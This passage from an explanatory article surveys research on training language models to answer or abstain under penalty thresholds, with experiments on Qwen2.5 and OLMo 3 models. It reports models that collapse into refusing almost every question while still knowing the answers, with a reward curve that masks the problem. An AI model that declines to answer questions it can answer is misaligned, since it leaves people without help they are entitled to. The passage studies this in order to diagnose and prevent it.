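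Once the model almost always abstains, it gets stuck, because nearly all of its attempts earn 0 and it rarely discovers that answering an easy question would score higher. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the pull of the usual penalty fades by the same factor as the reward signal. As the model shifts towards abstaining, the average reward rises from negative values towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Developers should therefore track the share of questions answered as well as the reward.

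The team tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions, making the choice between answering and refusing the first token of the reply. They measured the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 new questions that it could answer well:

- Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, in all three runs.
- When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.
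- When the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

Scaling the rewards can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Many developers subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. If a model answers once and abstains seven times, the scaled reward for that answer is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. As long as answers are this rare, training pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

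Three-valued rewards don't always lead to collapse. Che and colleagues mention two projects, TruthRL and TIAR, in which these rewards reduced false answers without causing runaway refusal. Both used a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is 50%. In the theory, collapse can occur only if answering everything loses points on average, and their training questions may also have been too easy for that.

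Exact match would make that condition easier to meet on select-all items. A model that judges 80% of options correctly, with independent errors, gets only 33% of five-option questions entirely right. If it answered them all, it would lose an average of 0.34 points per question with a penalty of 1, and it would lose points on average with any penalty above 0.49. This reward might therefore train a fairly knowledgeable model to decline to answer. Penalties on single options could similarly train it to select nothing. These are inferences from single-answer experiments, and a model that makes several judgements per question might behave differently.

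### Training a model to follow a threshold

If prompts alone don't make models follow a stated threshold, training on several thresholds might. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B, but used supervised learning instead of a reward, so the model learned by imitating example answers. Each of the 2,276 training questions appeared with a stated threshold of 0.5 and again with one of 0.9. The example was the model's own answer if that answer's estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon also included versions without a threshold, where the example was always an answer.

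The next table shows how often the trained models answered new questions. Moon added the version with four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) after seeing the first results.

| Stated threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, the opposite of what the rule requires. At 0.75, it scored no better than a model that always abstains. This may be partly because only 3% of the training examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so its training covered little besides always answering, sometimes answering and almost never answering.

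Training at four thresholds nearly eliminated reversals, where the model declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one. The share of questions with a reversal fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. The model also scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it hadn't seen in training. But it failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because at new thresholds its choices of which questions to answer matched the training rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. Moon ran this version only once, and it had 50% more training examples, so the improvement may not come from the additional thresholds alone.

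Both versions were sensitive to prompt wording. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made them answer about 93% of questions. Training at two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising the score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.05 to +0.09, though this was also a single run. The failure on OLMo 3 therefore doesn't show that models can't learn to follow thresholds.

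### A trained decision or an external cut-off

Researchers disagree about whether the model should be trained to decide when to answer, or a program should decide by applying a cut-off to the model's probabilities.

Moon's results on OLMo 3 favour the program. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and an error incurred a penalty matched to the threshold. The program's external cut-off scored 0.11 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.75, where the trained model scored almost zero. A developer can also change the cut-off without retraining. However, the program needs questions with known answers to calibrate the probabilities. At 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when it had 100 such questions, but better when it had 200. It also did worse than always abstaining at 0.9, and the earlier experiments showed that its calibration can fail on a different kind of question.

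Moon cites work in which models trained for a single high penalty beat an external cut-off. This is the best evidence for training a model to make the decision itself. The approach is practical if a product will always face the same penalty, but a benchmark that varies the penalty would need several models. Moon also cites a study in which a model was trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, but its decisions did not change with the threshold.

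Che and colleagues recommend training the model's confidence but leaving the cut-off out of training. Their model answers every question during training and earns a reward for correctness and calibrated confidence. A program decides after training which answers to show. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The team read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not apply to confidence stated in words.

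Training a model to state its confidence doesn't always work better than estimating that confidence with a second model. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the trained model was better calibrated than the second model on unfamiliar tests. On mathematics, both approaches had a calibration error of 0.10, but the second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Moon's attempt to train stated confidence worked on Qwen2.5-7B but failed on OLMo 3, where two of three runs produced a model that gave 29% for nearly every answer.

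The reward can also reflect how a program will later use a model's confidence scores. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for confidence scores that let it answer many questions while keeping errors below a chosen rate. Training for several error rates worked better than training for only the strictest. The reward has to compare answers to many different questions, because 32 attempts at one question were too few to give a stable cut-off.

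The case for an external cut-off is stronger for select-all items, because a developer may need to use the same beliefs under several rules. If a model reports the five example probabilities, a program can select {A, B} for per-option credit, {A, B, C} for F1 and {A} for a penalty of 3. A model trained directly on F1 returns only {A, B, C}, so the developer can't see that the model is much less confident about macadamia nuts than about chocolate. Separate probabilities aren't always enough for exact match, because the best answer can depend on how the options are related, so direct training may work better there. A developer could test this by training copies of one model on the same select-all items, rewarding some copies with exact match or F1 and others with a Brier score for each option, then comparing their selections under every rule.
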